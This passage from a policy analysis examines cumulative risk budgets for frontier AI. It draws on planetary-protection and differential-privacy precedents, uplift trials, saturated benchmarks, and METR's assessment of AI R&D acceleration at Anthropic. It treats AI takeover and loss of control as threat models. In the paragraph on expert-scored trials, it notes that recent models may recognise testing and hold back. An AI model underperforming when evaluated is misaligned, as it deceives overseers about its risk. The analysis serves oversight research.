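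This budget covers several dangers but only one year. Campos and colleagues state the limit per unit of time, usually a year, and do not carry past use forward, so a developer that used all of it last year starts this year with the full amount. They also suggest a register that lists, for each danger, the risk level of the riskiest model, so four models at 0.29% each would appear as 0.29%. *CENTRY* (2026), a method for estimating AI risk continuously, likewise adds up budgets for datasets, hardware and models, and requires the current risk to stay below the sum. Both schemes amount to a ceiling divided into parts, and the invented developer could hold its models at 0.10% a year forever without using up either budget.

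*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, derives a monthly risk limit from a total. It covers the period between the first AI that can fully automate programming and the first that outperforms top human experts at nearly all mental work. As an example, it assumes that this period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over. Regulation might cut that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Spread over three companies, 40% is roughly 1% per company per month. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk for a coming period, and the limit would apply to a weighted average of their estimates.

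Over 18 months, the monthly limit roughly matches the 40% total. A 40% chance is a cumulative hazard of 0.51, and three companies each at 1% a month add up to 0.54. But the rule doesn't limit the total. If regulation stretched the period to 30 months, three companies at the limit would reach 0.90, a 59% chance of takeover. If a fourth company joined, the 18-month total would be 0.72, a 51% chance. The group would also relax the limit if China sped up, so the 40% is not fixed either. It admits that 1% a month is enormously high compared with American aviation rules, which allow one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

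### A model of ceilings and deadlines

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan used these figures to ask whether a company could keep a monthly risk ceiling without falling too far behind. Gan models a company that divides its computing power, which doubles every six months, among customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research.

Hazard has two sources. State hazard comes from having a model in use and builds up month by month. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger model, and the total depends on how far the company advances, whatever its speed. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge S that shrinks both:

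hazard rate = (state hazard + step hazard per unit of capability × speed of advance) × e^(−S)

At full speed, the hazard rises from 0.0047 a month to 1.20 a month, and three quarters of the total comes in the last three months. A month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Gan chose 8.3% so that a 12-month pause at the start would match the AI Futures Project's figure of 40%.

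The ceiling on state hazard is 0.049 a month for three companies together, and no advance may come more than 12 months late, because a rival could then overtake. Without safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times the ceiling, so research has to halve it 5.8 times. Even if all computing power went to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, so all of them would take about 17. The company has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12-month delay. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no plan could meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

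Gan also describes a plan that works if productivity is at least 0.69 times the assumed figure. The company does only safety research for a year, then follows its original development path a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so that path needs an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Customers get no service until month 30, so they lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

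The 8% results from the plan, and the ceiling does not guarantee it. A company could stay at the ceiling for all 30 months, for a cumulative hazard of 1.48 and a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly more than the 75% in the model with no rule. Gan notes that a budget on cumulative hazard would limit the probability directly, but the same deadline would still make the budget hard to keep.

The model also shows the weakness of a budget without a ceiling. The 12-month pause that brings the total down to 40% still ends at a hazard of about 0.43 a month, nearly nine times the ceiling. A board that checked only the total would allow this and have very little time to react if its estimates were wrong.

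Because of state hazard, a company uses up the budget even when it does not advance its capabilities. In the version where safety research achieves nothing, a rule that cuts capability research to 7.7% of computing power raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the slower company keeps each dangerous model in use for longer and learns nothing that makes it safer.

Nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the hazard, and Gan calls the other figures judgements too. Gan's model covers only loss of control, and it assumes that the danger ends when the final AI model arrives and that regulators can observe the hazard. The 75% starting figure is at the high end. Gan cites forecasters who put the chance of AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%. Starting from a lower figure does not change the required productivity,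 as long as the ceiling falls in proportion.

### The budget for contaminating Mars

None of these proposals divides a fixed total among developers and years. Space agencies did something similar in the 1960s. Microbes from one country's careless landing might survive on Mars, multiply there and ruin the search for Martian life for every country. COSPAR, the international Committee on Space Research, therefore adopted a limit of 1 in 1,000 on the probability that missions would contaminate a planet during the "period of biological exploration", the time needed to search it for life.

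According to NASA's *When Biospheres Collide* (2015), the United States and the Soviet Union each received 4.4 in 10,000, and all other countries together received 1.2 in 10,000. NASA's quarantine officer divided the American share among missions based on their type and how many similar missions NASA expected. A contractor kept a ledger of the probability that each past mission had contaminated its target and the share given to each planned mission. The two Viking missions to Mars started with 0.72 in 10,000 each. NASA raised Viking's combined share from 1.44 to 2 in 10,000 after earlier Mariner missions succeeded.

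COSPAR gave up the budget in 1984, mainly because there was little basis for estimating the probability that microbes would grow on Mars. As the National Academies' *Policies and Practices in Planetary Protection* explains, the probability of contamination was a product of several factors: the number of microbes on board, the fraction left after sterilisation, and the chances that they would survive the flight, reach the surface, escape the spacecraft and grow. Engineers could count microbes and study crashes, but estimates of the probability of growth published between 1964 and 1978 differed by as much as ten orders of magnitude. A lander that used the whole 1 in 1,000 under the highest estimate would use 1 in ten trillion under the lowest. A later review by the National Academies called estimating the chance of contamination "difficult if not impossible".

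The shares were also unstable because each one depended on a forecast of how many missions would follow, as Barengoltz, Bergstrom and colleagues (1981) pointed out in *A Proposed New Policy for Planetary Protection*. If planners divided a budget among 60 expected landings and 180 took place, each at the planned level of risk, the total would be three times the limit. The paper, which proposed a replacement for the rules, also described how they had decayed, with each new project negotiating its own figures and many seeking waivers.

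The ledger also depended on everyone taking part. Western scientists believed that the Soviet probe Venus 3 had crashed into Venus in 1966 with an unsterilised main section, and that Zond 2 might have hit Mars. If it did, according to NASA's history, the microbes already on Mars would have far exceeded the total that COSPAR expected from all robotic exploration. *Planetary Contamination II* warned that stricter precautions could cost a great deal without much reducing the real chance of contamination. It urged COSPAR to estimate first how many microbes had already reached Venus and Mars, and how many more would arrive on Soviet missions.

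The policy changed partly because a decade of probes had found no sign of life on other planets, which made the requirements look excessive for missions such as Voyager. The new policy sorted missions into categories by target and type, and kept limits on things that technicians can count. For example, a Mars lander without life-detection instruments may carry at most 300,000 bacterial spores on its surfaces. But the time periods in the rules now restart with each mission, so the policy no longer sets one total for all missions.

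The weak factor in an AI budget is the chance that a model's abilities lead to a catastrophe. But a developer can keep testing and monitoring its models after release, whereas nobody could check whether microbes were growing on Mars.

### The period and the harms

COSPAR's period would end when the search for life finished, but the use of AI has no natural end, so a board has to choose a period. If the limit were 1% per fixed decade, a developer could use 1% in the last year of one decade and another 1% in the first year of the next. A rolling limit of 1% in any ten consecutive years prevents this. Even so, a century at the limit would carry a 9.5% chance of catastrophe.

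A budget with no end date is possible only if the hazard keeps falling towards zero. A developer whose hazard was 0.10% in its first year and halved every year after that would never use more than 0.20% in total. If the hazard stayed at 0.10% a year, the developer would eventually exhaust any finite budget.

The budget also has to cover harms that can happen before release. Campos and colleagues point out that a loss of control could happen while a model is in training. A budget that starts on release day would miss that risk and the risk from models that a company uses only internally. Based on Gan's two kinds of hazard, the board could deduct a fixed amount for training each stronger model and a further amount for every month that a model is in use. As with a ceiling, the board would need separate budgets for different levels of severity.

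### Shares for developers and dangers

If ten developers split a 1% ten-year budget equally, each would get 0.1%, or 0.01% a year. That is a tenth of the invented developer's starting rate, so its board could not approve even the first model without much better safeguards. The division also has to leave room for newcomers, as COSPAR did by reserving 12% for countries that had barely begun to explore space.

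The alternative is to let developers draw on one pool until it is empty. This rewards speed, because whatever a cautious developer leaves unused goes to its rivals. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models companies that compete for commercial leadership while sharing the risk of catastrophe. Each company gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the risk its speed adds, and each races harder as the number of companies grows. In the model, if a race at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, removing the prize for leading closes more than 90% of the gap between racing and a common rule. Fixing each developer's share in advance would remove one reason to race, but the commercial prize would remain.

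Shares also need a common unit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists comparability as unsolved, because some developers measure marginal risk and others do not. If one developer reports the risk it adds beyond that of models already on the market and another reports its total risk, the two figures cannot be meaningfully added.

A board that divides the budget among dangers has to decide whether a developer can offset more risk from one danger with less from another. The NRC restricts such offsets for nuclear plants. Suppose a board gives 0.4% to cyberattacks, 0.3% to biology and 0.3% to loss of control, and a developer that has used its cyber share asks to borrow from biology. The board can forbid such transfers, or allow this one only if it can estimate biological risk at least as well as cyber risk.

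### Saving, trading and earning risk back

A developer may use less than its share of the risk budget in a period because it actually ran at a lower hazard than planned. Letting it carry the unused part forward keeps the total within the budget, as long as the ceiling stops it from using everything at once.

But a safe period does not restore the risk budget already used. Suppose a board allows a 0.5% risk of catastrophe for each half of a decade, then returns the first 0.5% to the developer after a safe first half. The developer can then use 1% in the second half, so the chance of catastrophe over the decade, seen from the start, is about 1.5%. If the board did this after every safe period, the total risk would have no limit.

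The temptation is strong because catastrophes are unlikely. Stanford Research Institute's *A New Methodology to Integrate Planetary Quarantine Requirements into Mission Planning* (1975) described how this happens in spaceflight. Each possible source of contamination was so unlikely to cause any that planners would nearly always see the danger pass and conclude that they could relax the limits for the rest of the flight. NASA's increase for Viking was sound if the Mariner flights had turned out cleaner than forecast. If the only change was that no accident had happened, the increase gave back risk allowance that the earlier flights had already used.

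Risk from past years should still count against the budget, because the board adopted it to limit the chance of catastrophe over the whole decade. A developer could object that a risk it has survived can't hurt anybody, so it should not restrict future models. Past risk can no longer cause harm, but if the board stopped counting each year's risk when the year ended, it would be back to a yearly ceiling.

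Trading would let a developer with cheap safeguards sell part of its share to one whose safeguards are expensive. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes a similar market for computing power, with a yearly cap on the computing power that companies use to serve consumers but not on training. A developer trading risk may sell a part of its share that it has already used. Suppose a developer with a share of 0.06% estimates that it has used 0.03% and sells the other 0.03%. If it has actually used the full 0.06% and the buyer uses what it bought, the field exceeds its budget by 0.03%. Trading therefore rewards low estimates, so a board should allow it only if the same outside assessors estimate every developer's hazard.

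Safeguards slow the use of the remaining budget but don't restore what has been used. After two years the invented developer has used 0.29% and is using 0.21% a year. If that rate stayed constant, the remaining 0.71% would last 3.3 years. New safeguards that halved the rate would make it last 6.7 years. The 0.29% still counts as used unless better evidence shows that the original estimate was wrong, and such corrections must be able to raise the figure as well as lower it.

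A developer might also claim credit for risk it avoided, for example by arguing that its models would have reached 0.67% a year without its safeguards. *AI Cap-and-Trade* explains that companies in pollution markets earn credits by staying below a baseline, with no limit on how many they can earn, so total emissions can keep rising. Credits for avoided AI risk would have the same flaw, and nobody can observe the risk that would otherwise have existed.

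Models with downloadable weights need a separate rule because nobody can recall the copies. A model that runs only on its developer's servers stops using the budget when the developer withdraws it, but published weights keep using it. If a model adds 0.05% a year, publishing its weights at the start of a ten-year period commits 0.5%, half the budget, and the board should charge all of it on release day. The board should also charge for weights that are already public when the period starts, or the budget will leave out the risk they add.

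A developer that keeps publishing models uses up its budget faster each year. Suppose it publishes one model a year, each adding 0.02% to the annual hazard. It uses 0.02% in the first year, 0.04% in the second and 0.20% in the tenth, or 1.1% in total. A developer that replaced one hosted model with another of the same hazard would use 0.2% over the same ten years. The 1.1% is too high if attackers abandon old models for new ones, and too low if better tools make the old models more dangerous.

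### Why privacy budgets add up

Computer scientists have a working cumulative budget in differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006. It limits what anyone can learn about a single person from published statistics. The publisher adds random noise to each answer, so that including one person's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε at 0.1, the factor is about 1.105.

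A theorem guarantees that these losses add, so a publisher that answers ten questions at 0.1 each has a total loss of at most 1, a factor of 2.72. The ten factors, each an increase of about 10%, multiply as they do in risk creep, but ε is the logarithm of the factor, and logarithms add. The guarantee holds even if each question depends on earlier answers, and whatever else an attacker knows. The publisher can therefore fix a total before the first question, divide it as it likes and refuse to answer once it is used up.

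The publisher also knows each loss it records, because it sets the loss when it chooses how much noise to add. An AI developer can't set the chance of a catastrophe this way. It has to estimate the hazard, and the estimate may be wrong by a factor of ten without anybody noticing. It can add hazards across approvals, but the total will include any errors in the estimates.

Like the rule for published weights, the privacy budget allows no refunds, because nobody can take back a published answer. If a publisher grants itself a fresh budget every day, its total privacy loss has no limit.

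### When several developers could cause the same catastrophe

The addition rule needs care when any one of several developers could cause the same catastrophe. Suppose three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and each has a 10% chance of making it safe by the time it is built. The first to build one determines the outcome, because a safe system would stop any dangerous one that came later. The chance that at least one developer builds such an AI is 99.2%, and 90% of those cases end in disaster, so the total risk is 89.28%. With two developers it would be 86.4%, and with one, 72%.

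Adding the three 72% chances gives 216%, which is impossible. Converting each to a hazard of 1.27, adding the hazards and converting back gives 97.8%, which is still too high because this method counts the developers as three independent chances of disaster, when here only the first to succeed matters.

The mistake is in the figures entered for each developer. Hazards add exactly if each figure is the chance that the developer causes the catastrophe, given that its rivals exist and that no catastrophe has happened yet. Having two rivals lowers each developer's cumulative hazard from 1.27 to 0.74, because a rival may settle the outcome first. The three hazards add up to 2.23, which converts to the correct 89.28%.

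Counting only each developer's marginal risk against the budget would greatly understate the total. Each of the three identical developers adds 2.88 percentage points to the risk from the other two, so the amounts counted would sum to 8.64 points when the actual risk is 89.28%. *Quantified Risk Budgeting*, an unsigned website, recommends a method from finance called Euler allocation, which assigns risk to each part of a portfolio according to how fast the total rises as that part grows. The assigned amounts sum to the total only if doubling every part doubles the total. Hazards meet that condition, but large probabilities do not.

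This kind of overlap hardly matters at the levels in the invented example, where ten independent developers at 0.10% each have a combined risk of 0.995% instead of 1%. Shared causes matter at any level. If the 0.10% is the chance that a method all ten use has a hidden fatal flaw, their combined risk is also 0.10%, and adding their estimates overstates it tenfold. Misuse can overlap in the same way. If an attacker would settle for any of four similar models and makes one attempt, four developers who each estimate their risk as if they were alone would count that attempt four times.

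Other effects make the total risk higher than the sum of the individual risks. Williams and colleagues pointed out that two models may be more dangerous together than either is alone, and in Gan's model of the race, each company moves faster when it has more rivals. A developer that estimates its risk in isolation misses both effects. Someone therefore has to estimate the risk from the whole field before dividing it, and the ledger can list shared causes separately.

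Suppose the shared flaw adds 0.10% of risk a year and each of ten developers adds 0.02% of its own. The total is 0.30% a year, so a 1% budget lasts a little over three years. Adding up ten separate estimates of 0.12% would count the shared flaw ten times, giving 1.2% a year and using up the budget in ten months. The developers would still have to agree on whose share of the budget the 0.10% counts against, because none of them can remove the flaw from the others' models.

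## Measuring how far a model is from a frozen baseline

The budgets, ceilings and frozen baselines in the invented example assume the developer's risk is known. The board refuses release 5 because it would bring the yearly chance of catastrophe to 0.161%, but a real board could not measure that chance directly. Evaluators can measure how much better people do at a dangerous task with a model's help, how a model scores on a test that stays the same from year to year, and how fast models are improving. Converting any of these into a yearly chance of harm requires further estimates, which have their own errors.

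### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In an uplift trial, researchers assign people at random to work with or without a model and compare how many succeed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical biology laboratory. The team recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

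The 77 people in the model group could use the best models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The 76 people in the control group had the internet without AI, which meant search engines, Wikipedia, YouTube, online textbooks and scientific databases. The researchers blocked chatbots on the participants' devices and on the network, along with the AI summaries that search engines show above their results. Participants could read discussion forums but not ask questions there.

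The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people in the model group (5.2%) and five of the 76 in the control group (6.6%) did. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with the model cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

Other measures suggested some uplift. The model group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and got further on 21 of the 22 smaller steps. Hong and colleagues later added an analysis that pooled the tasks, and estimated that a model raises success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.4 (interval 0.74 to 2.62).

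Suppose a board froze its baseline at "the internet without AI", allowed a 50% increase and used this ratio as its measure of risk. The central estimate of 1.4 is below the limit of 1.5, but the top of the interval is far above it. The model would fail if the developer had to show that it was within the limit, but pass if the board had to show that it was over. The rule therefore has to specify who carries the burden of proof. Feng and colleagues' rules for medical software put it on the manufacturer.

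### How many people a small step needs

Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% in the control group and 40.4% in the model group, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. The tasks turned out to be much harder than expected, and with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The number of people needed in each group, for a test at the usual 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, is roughly

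n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

where p is the success rate without the model and q the rate with it. The squared difference at the bottom makes small steps very expensive to see.

| Success without the model | Success with the model | Ratio | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.5% | 1.1 | 31,200 |
| 5% | 6% | 1.2 | 8,150 |
| 5% | 7.5% | 1.5 | 1,470 |
| 5% | 10% | 2 | 430 |
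| 5% | 20% | 4 | 70 |

The top row shows one of the invented developer's quarterly steps, if success rates rise in proportion to risk. Even distinguishing a 6% success rate from a 5% one would take about 16,300 people split between two groups, more than a hundred times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited.

A frozen baseline helps because small increases from one release to the next add up when measured against it. But with a 5% starting rate, a trial with about 75 people per group can reliably detect only a fourfold or larger increase, and the invented developer would not reach that until release 15. To enforce a 50% tolerance, a board needs nearly 1,500 people per group.

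Trials need fewer people when the task is easier. If half the control group succeeds, about 1,560 people per group are enough to detect a 10% relative step, from 50% to 55%, compared with 31,200 for a harder task. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the gap between groups came closest to significance on growing cells, which most people managed (68.8% in one group and 55.3% in the other). But a model's help with an easy task may be a poor guide to its help with the hard tasks that hold attackers back.

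Developers also run trials in which people write plans and experts score them, which takes fewer people and no laboratory. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects Anthropic's results. Claude Opus 4 raised scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just under the factor of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning level. Anthropic then judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. It published no margins of error, so the rise and the fall may both be noise. The fall may also have occurred because recent models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may hold back.

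Trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues started theirs in June 2025 and published in February 2026. Two new models came out during the trial, and the researchers gave them to the model group partway through. A board that approves a release every quarter would get each model's trial results only after approving two more.

### Finding people who work without AI

An uplift trial against a pre-AI baseline needs a control group that works without AI, which is already hard to recruit in some fields. The clearest evidence comes from programming. In the first half of 2025, METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. That August, it started a larger experiment with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, randomly assigning each task to be done with or without AI.

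METR (2026) reported in February that the new results were unreliable. More programmers than before refused to take part because they would have to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. The measured time saving was 18% for programmers from the first study and 4% for new ones, and both margins of error included zero. METR thinks the true effect is probably larger, because the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI were missing.

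That bias is dangerous for an approval rule. If the people who benefit most from a model stay out of the trial, the model looks closer to the frozen baseline than it is, and the board approves it.

Secret use of AI in the control group has the same effect. Suppose a model doubles the success rate from 5% to 10%, and a fifth of the control group uses it anyway. The control group then scores 6%, and the measured ratio is 1.67 instead of 2. In Hong and colleagues' trial, four of the 76 people in the control group reported using AI tools for study help, in at most a quarter of the sessions, and excluding them changed no conclusion. People may under-report something the rules forbid, so four is a minimum. Still, novices who have never worked in a laboratory have no habit of using AI there, and a control group of this kind was evidently possible in 2025.

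Such a group probably does not represent a frozen date. Many people in a control group today have used chatbots for years, and Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training in using AI before dividing them into groups. A firewall that blocks chatbots still lets through web pages written with them. A board can archive a model or a test, but it can no longer recruit novices with as little exposure to AI as those of 2021 had.

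A board could archive a control group's results and compare later model groups with them. But Hong and colleagues' control group is too small to reuse this way, because five successes out of 76 are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 15%. A board that wants a pre-AI baseline for the next decade should probably pay for a much larger control group soon.

Another option is to give the control group an archived older model instead of no model. This makes recruitment easy, but the board has to multiply the results of successive trials to compare the newest model with the original baseline, which compounds their errors. If each trial measures the ratio between two successive models to within a factor of 1.5 either way, and the errors are independent, the total is uncertain by a factor of 2.25 after four trials. After twenty, it is uncertain by a factor of 6, which is nearly as large as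 the whole rise in the invented example.

An easier alternative to these trials is to ask people how much a model helps them. Anthropic used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, but METR (2026) concluded in a review that the answers gave little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. METR (2026) later described the method as flawed but useful alongside other evidence when it introduced its own survey.

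### Tests that run out

With a fixed test, an evaluator can give the same questions to an old model and a new one and compare the scores, without a control group. Human scores can also serve as a baseline once someone has recorded them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical laboratory problems, experts score about 22% and the best models scored about 52% in April 2026, according to Anterola and colleagues.

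Models now exhaust tests quickly. In March 2026 the best models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test whose puzzles people can solve. That November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup. On the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. Epoch AI, the research group that runs it, then declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer separate strong models from stronger ones.

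Suppose each release raises a model's odds of answering a question correctly by 65%. A model that scores 50% would score 62% after the next release, a clear gain. A model that scores 97.6% would score 98.5%, which is less than one extra correct answer on a 100-question test. The odds rise by the same proportion in both cases, but near the top of the scale a relative test would show almost no change, and one release after another would pass.

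Task length can serve as a longer scale. METR rates models by how long a human programmer would need for the hardest tasks the models can complete. Understanding AI lists results from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, a roughly 1,440-fold increase. Anterola and colleagues note that by May this scale was also nearing its limit, because it contained only a few tasks that the best models could not do.

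Tests of dangerous abilities have the same problem. OpenAI has acknowledged that its long written questions about biological threats are saturated. Anterola and colleagues found no biological test that was unsaturated, accepted beyond a single company and able to cover every stage of an attack. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's document of that name, Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated AI research had also saturated. SiliconANGLE quoted Anthropic as saying that it was less confident than before that its models were below its threshold for AI research.

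A board can no longer take reassurance from a saturated test, but a high score doesn't prove danger either. The models in Hong and colleagues' trial did very well on written biology tests but made no clear difference in the laboratory. Model users had trouble getting correct answers on the hardest design task, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. A board relying on written tests alone would have put those models much further from the baseline than the trial results did.

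Frozen questions also need a frozen setup. GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 rose to 100% when testers used software adapted to OpenAI's models.

The usual remedy is to introduce a harder test before the old one becomes too easy, and give both to the same models to convert new scores to the old scale. If tests became too easy as quickly as FrontierMath's top tier, a board with a ten-year budget would have to do this about eight times, and each conversion adds some error.

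### Five times the baseline rate

When no single test stays useful over time, evaluators can combine many tests into one index and measure how fast it rises. Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold of this kind for AI that speeds up AI research. A model crosses it if it makes AI progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months.

They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks and does not saturate as long as some of them remain hard. The baseline rate r₀ is the slope of a company's scores over a fixed past period. The current rate is

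r = (C₂ − C₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

where C₂ and t₂ are the score and release date of the company's newest top model, and C₁ and t₁ are those of an earlier one. The model crosses the threshold if r / r₀ is at least 5 and the two releases are at least three months apart.

Anterola and colleagues apply this to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 with a score of 161. Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, had scored 145, so the index rose at 43.6 points a year. Their baseline is the period from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when scores rose from 122 to 138 in 357 days, or 16.4 points a year. The ratio is 2.66, which is below the threshold. To cross it, Anthropic's models would have to gain about 20 points in three months, more than they gained in the entire baseline period.

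The factor of five comes from OpenAI's highest threshold for AI that improves itself, while Anthropic's threshold is doubled progress. Five times the normal rate for three months produces 15 months of progress, and twice the normal rate for a year produces 24, so both produce 12 months more progress than normal. Anterola and colleagues chose the five-times version because a company has to be further along to trigger it, so every company that accepts the other thresholds has implicitly accepted this one. As a minimum it is very permissive, since a developer could progress at four times the baseline rate indefinitely without reaching it.

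The baseline period has to stay fixed, like any other baseline, because a moving one can hide cumulative change. Suppose a company's rate of progress doubles every year and the evaluator always compares it with the year before. The ratio is always 2 and never reaches 5, although after five years the company is progressing 32 times as fast as at the start.

The choice of baseline period also matters, because progress may have sped up before anyone wrote the rule. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures of AI ability it examined, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A baseline that includes those models is steeper and makes later progress look less unusual.

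The measure is retrospective, since other models helped to build the newest one. A developer can also delay a release to lower its apparent rate of progress, so Anterola and colleagues would prefer to count from the day a model became available inside the company, but outsiders seldom know that date. More computing power can produce the same rise in the index as AI that does research, so the index alone can't identify the cause, though faster progress may call for more safeguards whatever the cause.

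### How Anthropic has worded its threshold

Anthropic at first set a single threshold for automated AI research, which a model could meet either by fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company or by causing "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling combines growth in computing power with more efficient algorithms. Anthropic (2026) records the later changes in a public log. In March 2025 the company split the two conditions into separate levels. By version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026, the acceleration threshold was the ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

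Version 3.1, in April 2026, replaced that sentence. Anthropic explained that readers could have taken it to mean doubling researchers' productivity, when the company meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve. The difference is large, because doubling productivity seldom doubles progress. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, effective scaling is ninefold a year, and doubling the rate of progress would make it 81-fold.

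The wording since then requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" double the rate of progress that it would expect without significant AI contributions to research. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that continuing the trend could bring even greater acceleration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that the policy also compares the pace with the fastest extended progress Anthropic has seen without such contributions. Alternatively, a model can still meet the threshold by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

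Anthropic described the April change as a clarification that did not significantly alter the policy, but it also changed the baseline from the average rate of progress in 2018–2024 to the rate of progress without AI contributions. The old baseline is fixed, while the new one is a hypothetical that Anthropic has to estimate again each time. Suppose progress now runs at 2.4 times the 2018–2024 average, and more staff and computing power alone would have brought it to 1.5 times that average. Progress has then more than doubled relative to the old baseline but is only 1.6 times as fast as the new one.

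The new baseline is better suited to Anthropic's question, which is how much AI itself adds. Unlike a baseline of last year's progress, it excludes AI's contribution. Its weaknesses are that it rises whenever the company hires more people or buys more chips, and that outsiders cannot check the estimate.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside measurement of this kind. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

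Anthropic invited METR to do the assessment. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models. METR's researchers spent eleven weeks on the assessment, from August to October, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the other evidence, which included benchmark scores of unreleased models, measures of computing power at each stage of training, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or to the unreleased models.

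The published part of the case rests on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's figures:

| Analysis | Pace compared with the baseline period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
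| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

METR offers two possible explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Including the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress was otherwise steady. An approver who sees only released models may therefore measure the distance from the baseline too late and underestimate it.

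METR's baseline is frozen but recent. Between March 2024 and October 2025, AI was already helping programmers and the first reasoning models arrived, so the pace would probably look more than doubled if measured against 2018–2024.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it. This estimate does not settle whether Anthropic met its own threshold. Suppose progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would have been 1.2 times the old one, so AI multiplied the pace by 1.67, which is less than double. For AI to have doubled the pace with the same 80% share, progress would have to reach 2.67 times its old pace. But this calculation assumes that AI contributed nothing during the baseline period. If it did contribute then, the ratio of the actual pace to the pace without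 AI would be higher.

People with much the same evidence disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In its public August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the company exceeded 2 overall. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models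 had not crossed it by then. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the later assessment as showing that Anthropic had crossed it.

With an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, no analysis could have distinguished 1.97 from 2. If the rule had counted the threshold as crossed once the margin of error included 2, there would have been little to argue about.

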